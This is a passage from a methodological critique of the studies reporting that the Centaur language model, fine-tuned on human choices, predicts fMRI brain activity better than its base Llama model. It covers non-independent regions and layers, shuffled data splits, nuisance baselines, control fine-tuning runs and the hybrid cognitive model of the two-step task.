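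The 21 regions outside the Schaefer atlas may come from the Harvard-Oxford atlas, because its subcortical part has 21 regions and Binz and colleagues took the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, from it. If they used all 21, six of the regions in the average are the whole cortex, the white matter and a ventricle in each hemisphere. The average would then count the cortex twice and include the ventricles, which contain fluid and no neurons.

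Scores from different regions of the same brain are related, partly because a participant who moves a lot or loses interest in the game adds noise almost everywhere. The regressions for all 121 regions also use the same vectors from the language model, so if Centaur's principal components happen to suit one participant's session, Centaur's score can rise in many regions at once.

Statisticians describe the effect of such dependence with the design effect. If each person contributes m measurements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

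D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The measurements then carry as much information about the average as n/D independent ones, and the t-statistic shrinks by a factor of √D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Centaur's average advantage is 0.01, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.1, and the correlation between regions is 0.5. Treating the measurements as independent gives t = 0.01 / (0.1/√11,374) = 10.7, which would be overwhelming evidence. But the design effect is 1 + 120 × 0.5 = 61, so the effective sample size is about 186 and t falls to about 1.4, which is not significant.

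| Correlation between regions | Design effect | Effective sample | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11,374 | 10.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 5,170 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 875 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 186 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 121 | 94 | 1.0 |

In the last row, all the regions of one brain carry the same information, and the effective sample is just the number of people.

The true correlation between regions' differences in score (Centaur's minus Llama's) has to be measured, and it could be well below 0.5. A participant who lies very still will have higher scores for both models in most regions, but subtracting one score from the other cancels much of this effect. With 121 regions, though, even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the apparent certainty.

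It is also unclear whether the brain tests were paired, because Binz and colleagues give no degrees of freedom for them. For the main choice result they report 1,985,732 degrees of freedom, two less than twice the number of responses, so that test treated the two models' predictions of the same responses as unrelated samples. For the magic-carpet choices they report 9,701, one less than the number of responses, so they compared the models response by response. An unpaired test ignores the correlation between the two models' scores, which usually makes a real difference harder to detect. If they used one for the brain data, it would have worked against Centaur, while counting regions as independent worked in its favour. A correct test could therefore give a weaker result than the published one or, less likely, a stronger one.

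### One difference per participant

The simplest solution is to calculate one number for each person. For participant i, the analyst averages the difference over all the regions:

dᵢ = (1/121) Σⱼ (Centaur's scoreᵢⱼ − Llama's scoreᵢⱼ)

and then runs an ordinary t-test on the 94 values:

t = mean(d) / (SD(d) / √94)

The average gap stays the same, and only its uncertainty changes. The analyst doesn't need to know the correlation between regions, because the spread of the 94 averages already reflects it. In the example above, the averages would have a standard deviation of 0.009 if the regions were independent and 0.071 if their correlation were 0.5. With an average gap of 0.01, a one-sided test gives P below 0.05 if the standard deviation is below about 0.058.

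It would also help to report how many of the 94 people had an average score that favoured Centaur. A count such as "70 of 94 people" is much easier to understand than a P-value based on 11,374 scores. If fine-tuning made no difference, each person's average would be equally likely to favour either model, and 56 or more of the 94 averages would favour Centaur only about 4% of the time.

Roughly speaking, Botos and colleagues report their video-game results by calculating a score for each participant, averaging these scores, and basing the error bars on the variation between participants.

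A mixed model is more flexible, because it keeps the separate regions:

dᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall gap, uᵢ and vⱼ are how far participant i and region j depart from it, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. This is useful if some scores are missing, or if the analyst wants to estimate the gap in each region as well as the average. But this simple version assumes that any two regions of the same brain are equally related, whereas neighbouring regions are probably more alike. Averaging across regions within each person avoids that assumption.

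Binz and colleagues write that their significant results survive correction for multiple comparisons because the number of observations is generally large. A large number doesn't help if many of the observations repeat the same information. This problem also affects their choice results, where nearly a million test responses come from only about 6,000 people. But the gains there are much larger relative to any plausible error.

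Two features of the data suggest that the two-step result would survive. Ninety-four people is a large sample for fMRI, and both models' scores come from the same scans, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. Centaur's lead at every layer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the states at neighbouring layers are nearly the same.

### The sentence-reading result

For the second dataset, Binz and colleagues used the code that Tuckute and colleagues had published and replaced only the language model.

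Centaur had a small advantage across the layers, but it was not significant at any single layer. Pooling the layers gave an average gain in correlation of 0.007 (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013, P = 0.045).

They pooled the layers by inverse-variance weighting, a standard method for combining the results of several studies. If layer k has a gain of dₖ with a standard error of sₖ, the pooled gain and its standard error are

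β = Σ(dₖ/sₖ²) / Σ(1/sₖ²)

SE = 1 / √Σ(1/sₖ²)

More precise estimates get more weight, and each new estimate reduces the pooled standard error. With ten equally precise estimates, the pooled standard error is about 3.2 times smaller than that of any one of them. This is correct for ten separate experiments with different participants, because their errors tend to cancel out. Cochran's 1954 article, which Binz and colleagues cite for the method, is about combining estimates from different experiments.

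Centaur's gain was consistent across layers, but this is weak evidence that the gain is real. The analysis compares every layer with the same 1,000 brain responses from the same five readers, so the same noise affects every layer's score. If that noise happens to favour Centaur at layer 20, it will very probably favour it at layer 21 as well.

The published interval implies a pooled standard error of about 0.0033. If this came from ten equally precise layers, each would have a standard error of about 0.010. If the layers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the correct pooled standard error would be 0.0077, and the interval would run from about −0.008 to 0.022. The number of layers and the correlation are again invented, but their exact values hardly matter because the published result is so close to the significance threshold. With ten layers, a correlation of just 0.01 would raise P above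 0.05. Binz and colleagues don't mention any correction for this dependence.

A better analysis would average the gain over the layers and estimate the uncertainty of that average by resampling the sentences. The analyst would draw 1,000 held-out sentences at random with replacement, recalculate the gain at every layer from their predictions, average over the layers, and repeat this several thousand times. The spread of the averages would reflect the dependence between layers because every layer uses the same resampled sentences.

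Choosing one layer in advance would be simpler still. It would not have produced a significant result here, because no individual layer was significant.

Neither approach shows that the result would hold for other readers, which is hard to show with only five people. Even if Centaur scored higher for all five when each was analysed separately, the chance of that without a real effect would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

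### A gain, or just no loss?

Binz and colleagues write in the published paper that the main goal of the sentence analysis was to show that alignment with the brain in unrelated settings "remains intact" after fine-tuning. In their preprint, they had concluded from the same numbers that alignment increases, "although only marginally", even for material far from the training data, and that this highlights the model's ability to generalise. The published claim is weaker, and the data support it better.

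To show that something remains intact, one should decide how large a loss would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) uses a similar approach to compare language models with related models that also process images. It counts two models as practically equivalent if the difference in their fMRI scores lies within ±0.01 on the Fisher z scale, a transformation of the correlation:

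z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

All three pairs of models passed this test for the whole cortex when the comparison used their internal states. In the pair based on Qwen2, for instance, the difference was 0.0011, with an interval from −0.0022 to 0.0043.

GPT2-XL scored 0.38 on the sentences in the original study. Near that score, Centaur's gain of 0.007 corresponds to roughly 0.008 on the z scale, which is within the margin. The upper end of the gain's interval corresponds to about 0.015, which is outside the margin, so the two models have not been shown to be equivalent either. The margin comes from a different dataset and is only a rough guide.

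There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning did not seriously lower the score. Even the wider interval in the example above, which allows for a correlation of 0.5 between layers, excludes a loss of more than about 0.01. Fine-tuning on millions of human choices could have damaged what Llama had learned about ordinary sentences, but apparently it did not. This isn't evidence that learning to predict choices makes a model's response to language more like a reader's.

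### Replications and related work

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of either brain result or a reanalysis with participants as the unit of analysis. Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's behaviour. Orr and colleagues criticised the interpretation of the brain data without analysing new data, and called the claim that Centaur is the state of the art in neural alignment "serious overreach".

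*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses the same two-step scans but is not a replication, partly because the original internal states were unavailable. Other groups can regenerate these states with modest computing by running the released adapter on transcripts of the scanned sessions. Once the scores exist, the participant-level test would take only a few lines of code.

The results on choices have received more attention than those on brain activity. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) re-evaluates the original Centaur and repeats the fine-tuning on several other base models to produce models such as Qwentaur, Smoltaur and Olmotaur. On one two-step experiment, the average negative log-likelihoods it lists are mostly between 0.53 and 0.55, so rather different models predict these choices about equally well. It would be interesting to know whether their brain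 scores are also close.

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) specialises models in six areas of cognition and compares each with the brain systems that earlier studies linked to that area. According to its title, the specialised models match those systems better. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to particular parts of the brain, but it doesn't show that training on people's choices does so. The paper also describes conflicting results from earlier studies of other kinds of fine-tuning, which is a good reason not to rely on a single fine-tuned model.

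### What a stronger test would need

Even a perfect analysis of the 94 participants would compare only one fine-tuned model with one base model. The adapters start from partly random numbers and the training texts usually arrive in random order, so a second fine-tuning run would produce a somewhat different Centaur with a somewhat different brain score. If repeated runs gave gains anywhere between −0.01 and 0.02, a gain of 0.01 in one run would be weak evidence about the general effect of behavioural fine-tuning, however many people were scanned. One run takes about five days on a single processor, so five runs with different random seeds would take about 25 processor-days, which is feasible for many research groups.

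Saving copies of the model during training would help to show what causes the gain. Training on about 54,000 participants' sessions in batches of 32 takes roughly 1,700 steps. A researcher could save the model after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps and at the end, then measure how well each copy predicts choices and brain activity. If both improve together, a link between them becomes more plausible. If the brain score reaches its final level within the first 100 steps while choice prediction keeps improving, the brain score may have risen only because the model became familiar with the transcripts' format. A researcher could also deliberately train the model for too long, so that it overfits. Its predictions for new participants should then get worse, and the brain score should fall too if it depends on the same information.

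A model that does better on behaviour may not be better at predicting brain activity. Among the reasoning models that Botos and colleagues tested on video games, DeepSeek V4-Pro was the strongest on behaviour, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B best predicted players' brain activity.

The test should also include other base models. The same analysis could compare Minitaur and each of the models from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* with the base model it was built from. If fine-tuning raised the score for Llama but not for Qwen, for example, the gain might depend on something peculiar to Llama, such as how clearly it represented the events of the game before fine-tuning.

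The brain scans should also come from new kinds of task. The cover stories in the scanner were new to Centaur, but its training included three experiments with the same underlying game, the two-step task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that a model will do better on tasks related to its training data. This concern is reasonable even though the training included no brain scans, because training on the game may have taught Centaur which events to track. The video-game scans that Botos and colleagues used would be a more demanding test.

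Some of the new scans should come from tasks where fine-tuning did not improve the prediction of choices, such as the long sequential decision task, where Centaur had no clear advantage over Llama. If the brain score rises because the model predicts choices better, it should rise little or not at all in that task. A clear gain would suggest that fine-tuning had changed something else about the model.

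Whatever the task, the researcher should specify the layer and the main comparison before looking at the new scores. Layer 20 would be a natural choice, because the sentence-reading scores peaked there and Binz and colleagues used it for their results by region. The main result would be each participant's average difference at that layer, and the researcher would report the other layers alongside it.

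## Controls for untrained networks, other fine-tuning and simple signals

Even if a better test confirmed that Centaur predicts brain activity better than Llama, the gain might come from training on the transcripts, regardless of which choices they recorded. Some of both models' success at predicting brain activity may not depend on their training at all. Researchers can test both possibilities by running the same regression with other models and with simpler descriptions of the task.

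| Comparison | What the difference in score reflects |
|---|---|
| Untrained control against chance | the input text and the architecture |
| Llama against the untrained control | ordinary pretraining |
| Llama fine-tuned on something else against Llama | further training of any kind |
| Centaur against Llama fine-tuned on something else | training on human choices |

### Untrained networks that predicted brain activity

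An untrained control has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, so it has learned nothing about language. Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that untrained transformers still scored well above zero, and suggested that the architecture itself makes a network's computations more brain-like. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) describe how later work built on this idea in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues in 2024 attributed the untrained scores to attention and to the way the models split text into tokens. They proposed viewing the brain's language processing as an untrained encoder that feeds a trained decoder.

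Position in the text could also explain why a random network predicts brain activity. The network's attention spreads roughly evenly over the earlier tokens, so each internal state is something like a mixture of the current token and a running average of everything before it. If a text opens with 300 tokens of instructions, these make up half of the average after 600 tokens and 4% after 7,000. A regression can use this change to estimate how far into the text a state lies. If brain activity also changes with position, the random network will predict some of it.

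In 2024, Feghhi, Hadidi and Song made a similar argument in the preprint *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They found that sentence length, position and static word embeddings (which give each word the same vector in every context) could explain most of trained models' scores on one dataset. The 2026 study extends this to three datasets and many more models. It appeared in *Nature Communications* after circulating as the preprint *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*.

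### How shuffled splits inflate a score

Schrimpf and colleagues used the same three datasets, with shuffled splits. A shuffled split holds out measurements at random, so the sentences just before and after a test sentence are often in the training data. A contiguous split holds out whole passages or stories.

In a passage of four sentences, the brain responses might be 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 only because the reader's attention or the scanner drifts. The language model's vectors for these sentences are also similar, because its input at each sentence includes the ones before it. If the analyst holds out the second sentence, its vector lies close to those of the first and third, so the regression predicts a value between 1.0 and 1.4, close to the actual 1.2. The regression has interpolated between neighbours without using the sentence's meaning.

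Even a weak resemblance between neighbours is enough. If neighbouring responses have a correlation of φ, those two steps apart φ², and so on, the best estimate from the two neighbours correlates with the held-out response at

√(2φ² / (1 + φ²))

For φ = 0.3 this is 0.41, which is higher than Centaur's best average score on the two-step task.

Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that encodes only how close sentences are in time. Each sentence starts with a 1 in its own column and 0 everywhere else, and smoothing then spreads the 1 into the columns of neighbouring sentences in the same passage. The second sentence of four might become (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). Under a contiguous split, this baseline has to score zero because the columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros in the training data, so the regression learns nothing about them. Under a shuffled split, it predicted brain activity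 about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, in all three datasets.

To measure how much of a model's success a baseline can account for, they used

Ω = 1 − (R²(baseline and model) − R²(baseline)) / R²(model)

where R² is the variance explained in held-out data. If the model explains 10% alone, the baseline 8% and the two together 11%, the model adds only 3 points to the baseline, and Ω is 70%.

### Position and word rate

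Switching to contiguous splits lowered GPT2-XL's scores but left them above zero. Hadidi and colleagues then tested how much of the remaining scores simple signals could explain. One signal was position, meaning a sentence's place in its passage, a word's place in its sentence, or the time since a story began. Another was word rate, the number of words in a sentence or, for the stories, in the two seconds of speech matched to each scan. For the passages, they also added GloVe, a static word embedding.

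| | Passages (fMRI) | Sentences (electrodes) | Stories (fMRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Material | 627 sentences in 168 passages | 52 sentences of eight words | 8 stories, 1,317 scans |
| Ω for closeness in time (GPT2-XL, shuffled) | over 80% | over 50% | nearly 100% |
| Ω for simple signals (GPT2-XL, contiguous) | over 85% | over 80% | nearly 100% |
| Ω for position and word rate (untrained GPT2-XL, contiguous) | over 98% | over 98% | over 98% |

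Adding GPT2-XL to the simple signals significantly improved the predictions in only about 3.4% of the voxels in the passage data, 4.7% of the electrodes and none of the 60 brain regions in the story data. Adding the untrained network to position and word rate did not improve the predictions anywhere. This removes the main reason to think the transformer architecture is brain-like in itself, at least on these data.

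Shuffling also changed which models and layers did best. In the passage data, the scores of GPT2-XL's 48 layers under the two kinds of split were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens). Early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, and middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. The link reported in 2021 between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared among models that use context. Using the same flawed split for two models therefore doesn't make a comparison between them reliable.

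This result calls for caution because the datasets are small, and a large model can overfit them more easily than a baseline with a few features. Word position can also correlate with comprehension. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so a signal that only counts words will predict it.

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with the criticism of shuffled splits when reviewing the preprint, but worried that readers would treat it as condemning the whole field. The review cites a study of 100 people in fMRI and 95 in magnetoencephalography that used contiguous splits and found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. Similarly, Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets. But only one of the eight studies they identified as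 using shuffled splits clearly reported it, so the code is worth checking.

Nastase also found a smaller data leak in the preprint, which standardised the predictors over the whole dataset before splitting it. The published version calculates the mean and standard deviation from the training data alone and applies them to the test data.

### A growing transcript and a drifting scanner

A shuffled split would be particularly bad for the two-step task. The model's input at event 200 is its input at event 199 plus a few words, and the blood responses to the two events overlap. If a random two thirds of the events went into the training data, 89% of test events would have at least one immediate neighbour there.

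Binz and colleagues tested on a separate scanning block, which avoided the inflated scores that shuffled splits can produce. Their 100-second high-pass filter would not have been enough on its own, because shuffled splits still inflated scores on the passage and story data, which had already been filtered with cutoffs of 200 and 125 seconds.

But splitting by block does not remove a trend that repeats in every block. Suppose a region's responses decline steadily during each block and recover in the break. A regression on position in the session, fitted to blocks 1 and 2, gives a slope only a quarter as steep as the real decline because responses recover between the blocks. It still predicts a decline in block 3, and the correlation does not depend on how steep the predicted decline is. If the decline accounts for 1% of the variance in block 3, position alone gives a correlation of 0.10.

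The high-pass filter removes most of a slow decline in the signal itself, but not a decline in the strength of the response to each event. For example, a player's visual cortex may respond less to the coins as the game goes on. Each response is still a brief rise and fall, much faster than the cutoff, so the filter leaves it in. The beta estimates then shrink over the block, and a language model whose states track position in the transcript can predict this.

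Llama and Centaur can both track position, so position cannot easily explain a difference between them unless fine-tuning made Centaur represent it more clearly. That is possible, because Centaur was fine-tuned on thousands of long, repetitive sessions and the difference between the models may be small.

A baseline for the two-step task would be easy to build. It needs three columns for the kind of event (first choice, second choice or feedback), plus columns for the round number within the block, the round number within the session, and the time since the previous event. Word rate matters little because every round has nearly the same wording. The analyst would add this baseline to both Llama's and Centaur's states, with its own ridge penalty so that the thousands of other features do not outweigh it, and check whether Centaur still outperforms Llama. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?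 Prediction Scores Are Not Enough* (Jia, 2026) includes comparisons with nuisance baselines in a general framework for such studies.

Another control is to predict one player's brain activity from the model's states for a different player with the same cover story, matched by round and event. The swapped states match the player's own in event type, position and approximate transcript length, but they reflect another player's choices and rewards. Any remaining score does not depend on what this player did or saw, except that a little of that information would survive the swap if players faced the same drifting reward chances. If Centaur still led Llama by the same margin, its advantage could hardly come from better value estimates. The analyst already has everyone's states, so this control requires only new regressions.

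Shuffling the test responses one by one to estimate chance removes the similarity between neighbouring responses, which makes chance scores look less variable than they are. Nastase suggests rotating the whole time series by a random amount, or shuffling it in longer chunks. Both methods mostly preserve slow fluctuations in the responses while breaking their alignment with the text.

A still stricter test would restart the transcript at the beginning of each block, so that the test block's input no longer contains rounds from the training blocks. But the model would also lose some of the history a player has learned from. Either the removal of this overlap or the loss of history could explain a smaller lead for Centaur, so the test is most useful when the lead does not shrink.

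### The controls in the Centaur study

Binz and colleagues included an untrained control, a randomly initialised transformer with the same architecture, in both of their brain analyses. They plot its scores but do not discuss them. The vertical axis of the two-step plot starts at 0.20, so if the control's whole curve is visible, the untrained network reached a correlation of at least 0.20. It therefore explained at least 4% of the variance, compared with about 14% for Centaur at its best layer.

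An untrained network is a weak baseline in this task. It spreads its attention over the whole transcript, so late in a session the latest coin hardly affects its state, and the regression gets little from that state beyond the kind of event and the position in the session. Llama could do better simply because it can attend to the latest result in the text. Simple labels for the options, the transition and the reward would be a tougher comparison, because they describe the events of the round without using a language model.

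The untrained control is more informative for the sentence-reading data. Every sentence has six words and the model processes each sentence separately, so position and word count cannot explain the untrained network's score. The score would have to depend on something about the words themselves. For example, rare words often split into several tokens, which can affect the activations of even a random network.

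Shuffled splits are also less of a problem here, because these sentences are unrelated to each other. Interpolation works only if neighbours in time have similar vectors as well as similar brain responses. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) splits the same 1,000 sentences at random for this kind of test, although it keeps passages and stories together in its other datasets.

Binz and colleagues also checked whether other kinds of fine-tuning would make Llama better at predicting human choices. They tested three existing variants of Llama on Psych-101: Nemotron, fine-tuned to follow instructions; Hermes, fine-tuned for several purposes, including role-play and long conversations; and Reflection, fine-tuned for reasoning. None predicted human choices better than the base model. This is good evidence that the behavioural gain depends on something more specific than further training.

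However, they report no brain scores for the three variants, and nobody else appears to have published any. The behavioural result cannot replace those scores, because a variant could be no better than Llama at predicting choices and still represent the rounds of a game more clearly, which might raise its brain score. The variants were also not trained on Psych-101 transcripts, so even low brain scores would leave open whether Centaur gains from the human choices or from practice with this kind of text.

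### Changing only the training data

A cleaner design keeps the architecture and training method the same and changes only the data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* does this with ordinary pretraining. It compares five small models trained on simple stories with 20 trained on computer code, using the same brain datasets. Its main measure, specified in advance, is each model's average score over all twelve layers, and it treats separately trained models as independent replicates. According to its title, natural-language training shapes the match with the brain. If training on any structured text improved the match, the code models would have benefited too.

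*From Language to Cognition* (2025) measured brain alignment at 34 points during pretraining, over 300 billion tokens, for eight model sizes. Alignment followed the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that pretraining might raise Llama's score for sentence reading but do little for its score on a task about rewards. It would be worth measuring the effect of pretraining separately in each of the two datasets.

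*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* uses a different method to separate general from specific effects. It scores each of six specialised models on each of six matching brain regions, giving a six-by-six grid. If fine-tuning of any kind helps, scores should rise across the grid. If specialisation matters, each model should do best, relative to the other models, in its own region. The test compares the intended pairing of models and regions with every other one-to-one pairing. There are 720 pairings in total, so the smallest possible P-value is 1/720, or 0.0014.

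This design would suit behavioural fine-tuning because Psych-101 already contains distinct kinds of task. A researcher could train one model on memory experiments, another on bandits and so on, with the same number of choices for each. The design needs a fair number of models, though, because three allow only six pairings, and P then cannot fall below 0.17.

### The missing runs

For Centaur, the most useful control would be a model fine-tuned on a version of Psych-101 in which the link between situations and choices is broken. Shuffling the choices in the transcripts would break that link, but it would also change how the games appear to work. In one game, players choose between two spaceships, and each ship flies to its usual planet on 70% of flights and to the other planet on 30%. If a player picks each ship half the time and the researcher replaces the picks at random, each ship appears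 to fly to each planet on 50% of flights. The model would then learn from a game in which the choice of ship doesn't affect the destination, so players would have no reason to plan. Some transcripts would also show players pressing keys for options that were not on offer.

A better control leaves the text intact and changes only the target answers. At each choice, the model would read the real history but be trained to predict a key drawn at random from the available options. The adapters could learn the format and which keys are possible, but nothing about why people choose as they do. Because this is easy to learn, the adapters may change less than Centaur's did. The researcher should therefore report how far each model's internal states moved from Llama's.

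A second control would use the real transcripts but apply the loss to the words that report results and new situations, on about as many tokens as there are choices. This would teach the model to follow the events of an experiment without training it to predict the participant. A third would train on sessions in which a simple reinforcement-learning program played the games. The program's choices would depend on reward, as a person's do, but without human quirks. Writing such programs for all 160 experiments would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the bandit games and the two-step task, and to train a version of Centaur on the same subset for comparison.

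| Control model | If it scores like Llama | If it scores like Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, Hermes or Reflection | general-purpose fine-tuning is not enough | the gain does not require data from experiments |
| Real transcripts, random answers | the gain depends on what the model learns to predict | practice with the format is enough |
| Real transcripts, loss on results and situations | predicting the person matters | following the events of the task is enough |
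| Choices by a simple learning program | something specific to human choices matters | learning how choices depend on reward is enough |

Real results would probably fall in between. If Llama scored 0.350, a control 0.356 and Centaur 0.360, the control would reproduce 60% of Centaur's gain over Llama. Differences this small are hard to measure, even with a participant-level test and several training runs. A null result would also be ambiguous if the control had failed to learn its own task. The researcher can check this by testing the control on held-out transcripts.

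Training each of the last three controls would take at most about as long as training Centaur, or less with the smaller Llama behind Minitaur. Nemotron, Hermes and Reflection need no training. Anyone who has prepared the two-step transcripts and scans could load these models at the same four-bit precision as Llama and run them through the existing regressions.

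## Controls using cognitive models and the participant's own movements

Psychologists have a small cognitive model of the two-step task that calculates a player's values and surprises directly. Binz and colleagues tested this model too, and it predicted brain activity much less well than Centaur or Llama. The language models may capture much more of what happens in the brain during the game. The gap could also arise because the cognitive model produces only a handful of numbers, none of which describes what was on the screen or which button the player pressed.

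### The hybrid model

The model comes from Daw and colleagues and combines a habit-like learner with a planner. In the spaceship game, the habit-like learner keeps a value for each ship and each alien, and has two surprises per round:

δ₁ = Q(alien) − Habit(ship)

δ₂ = r − Q(alien)

The first surprise comes on arrival, if the chosen alien is worth more or less than the player expected from the ship. The second comes with the result r, which is 1 for treasure and 0 for nothing. The learner then updates both values:

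Habit(ship) ← Habit(ship) + α₁(δ₁ + λδ₂)

Q(alien) ← Q(alien) + α₂δ₂

The parameter λ sets how much the final result counts towards the ship's value. At λ = 1 the two surprises add up to r − Habit(ship), so the ship's value moves straight towards the result. At λ = 0 it moves towards the alien's previous value instead.

The planner uses the same alien values but combines them with the flight odds. If ship V usually flies to planet S and ship F to planet M, then

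Plan(V) = 0.7 × (best alien on S) + 0.3 × (best alien on M)

Plan(F) = 0.3 × (best alien on S) + 0.7 × (best alien on M)

The model mixes the two kinds of value and turns the result into a probability:

Mix(ship) = w × Plan(ship) + (1 − w) × Habit(ship)

P(V) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁[Mix(V) − Mix(F) + ps]))

Here w is the weight on planning, and s is +1 if the player chose V last time and −1 if they chose F, so p measures stickiness, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the reward. The choice between aliens depends only on their values and has its own parameter, β₂, so the model has seven parameters in total. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* uses a simpler version with one learning rate, one β and no stickiness.

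In an example round, the player picks V, lands on M after a rare transition, asks alien G and gets treasure. Both ships start with a habit value of 0.5, G is the best alien on M with a value of 0.4, and the best alien on S has a value of 0.5. The parameters are close to the medians that Daw and colleagues found: α₁ = 0.5, α₂ = 0.4, λ = 0.6, w = 0.4, β₁ = 5 and p = 0.1.

The arrival is slightly worse than expected (δ₁ = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1), and the treasure is better than expected (δ₂ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6). The habit value of V rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.36) = 0.63, and the value of G rises to 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64.

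| | Ship V | Ship F |
|---|---|---|
| Habit value before the round | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Habit value after | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Planned value before | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Planned value after | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Mixed value after | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The planner now assigns F a higher value than V, but habit has more weight, so V still has the higher mixed value. The player would choose V again 57% of the time without stickiness and 69% of the time with it.

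### Surprise as a regressor

Researchers normally use such a model to look for one quantity at a time. To look for surprise, for example, they run the model over a player's choices and results and place a spike at each arrival and result, with a height equal to the surprise. They then smear the spikes with the blood response curve and use the resulting time course as a regressor. If a voxel's weight is reliably positive, its signal rises with surprise.

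Daw and colleagues used two regressors. The first was the habit-like surprise, and the second was the difference D between the planner's surprise and the habit-like one. If the surprise in some region mixes the two with a weight w, it equals

δ_habit + wD

so a purely habit-like region should give D no weight. In the example, the planner's surprise on arrival is 0.4 − 0.47 = −0.07 and the habit-like one is −0.10, so D is 0.03. At the result, D is always zero because both learners use the same alien values. The test for planning therefore depends entirely on the arrivals, and a general difference in activity between arrivals and results could distort it. Daw and colleagues added corrections for this, and found that both regressors predicted activity in the ventral striatum.

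Feher da Silva and colleagues, whose study supplied the scans for the Centaur test, dispute this finding. In *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors*, they argue that flaws in the earlier analyses probably produced spurious results. With more appropriate methods, they found no evidence of habit-like prediction errors in the ventral striatum. They also found that instructions which led to more correct planning reduced mental effort, although the usual theory holds that planning is the more effortful strategy.

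A mixture that fits people's choices may not fit their brain activity. If the regression includes only the mixed surprise, with w taken from behaviour, it could fit the striatum poorly and make Centaur look better by comparison. Entering the habit-like and planned quantities as separate columns avoids this, because the regression can then fit their weights separately for each region.

The signals may also be widespread. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* recorded single neurons in four brain regions of macaques performing a two-step task. According to one of the paper's reviewers, all four regions seemed to encode some of the variables, but planning information was clearly stronger in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate. Both of these regions would be sensible additions to a test of whether Centaur's advantage comes from planning.

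### Why the cognitive model did so badly

Binz and colleagues plot the cognitive model's average score as a dashed line and describe the drop as "substantial", but don't give the number in the text. They attribute the drop to Centaur's more expressive internal states. They don't list in their methods section which of the cognitive model's quantities they used as predictors.

Llama predicted brain activity much better than the cognitive model did, and better prediction of choices can't easily explain this. In the magic-carpet test by Binz and colleagues, which used a separate group of players, Llama predicted choices slightly less well than the cognitive model. Llama's states therefore probably contained other information that the regression could use.

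Binz and colleagues shared the cognitive model's parameters across all participants, which might explain its worse fit. The version in their code has five parameters, with one learning rate and one β. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that the same model reaches an average negative log-likelihood of 0.59 when its parameters come from other players in the magic-carpet study. Centaur still fits much better, at 0.51.

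Shared parameters are normal in this kind of work. Daw and colleagues also used shared values for every parameter except w when they made their regressors, because noisy individual estimates would have changed the scale of the regressors from person to person. The exact learning rate also makes little difference to surprise. If treasure arrives at random half the time, the surprises from learning rates of 0.2 and 0.6 correlate at 0.93, since both contain the same result r. The expected values correlate less, at 0.81.

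A bigger problem is the information that values and surprises leave out. They don't directly indicate whether an event was a choice or a result, which matters a great deal if the analysis pools the two. They also don't describe the pictures, the button or the time since the session began. Llama's states contain at least some information about all of these except the button's position, which depends on how the options were laid out on the screen.

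A linear regression also can't use all the information in the cognitive model. Suppose a region responds to the difficulty of a decision, so that its activity depends on the absolute difference between the ships' values. If V is better as often as F, and by the same amounts, the absolute difference is uncorrelated with the signed difference. The regression would then score zero, even though the two values completely determine the region's response. A language model may already represent difficulty along some direction in its states, which the regression can use directly.

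### A fairer comparison

The simplest repair is to add the missing information to the cognitive model as columns for the kind of event, the options shown, the transition, the reward, the chosen option, the button, the absolute difference in value and the absolute size of each surprise. The model is still small, and a person can understand every column.

The number of predictors would still be unequal, because Centaur can have up to 299 components. Expanding the cognitive model may be better than cutting Centaur down to match it, since Centaur's largest components may contain little about values. An analyst can pass the cognitive model's columns through a layer of random weights with a simple nonlinearity, which turns perhaps 20 numbers into several hundred, and then apply the same reduction and ridge regression as for Centaur. This adds no new information about the game, but it gives the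 regression many more combinations of the columns to choose from. If the cognitive model's score rises a lot, part of Centaur's lead came from the format of its predictors.

Even a fair contest only shows which model scores higher. Variance partitioning also shows how much their predictions overlap. The analyst fits one regression on the cognitive model, one on the language model and one on both together, then compares their R² on the same test events:

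only in the language model = R²(both) − R²(cognitive model alone)

only in the cognitive model = R²(both) − R²(language model alone)

shared = R²(language model alone) + R²(cognitive model alone) − R²(both)

Suppose the cognitive model, with its extra columns, explains 8% of the variance in some region. The other numbers here are also invented:

| | Alone | With the cognitive model | Beyond the cognitive model | Shared |
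|---|---|---|---|---|
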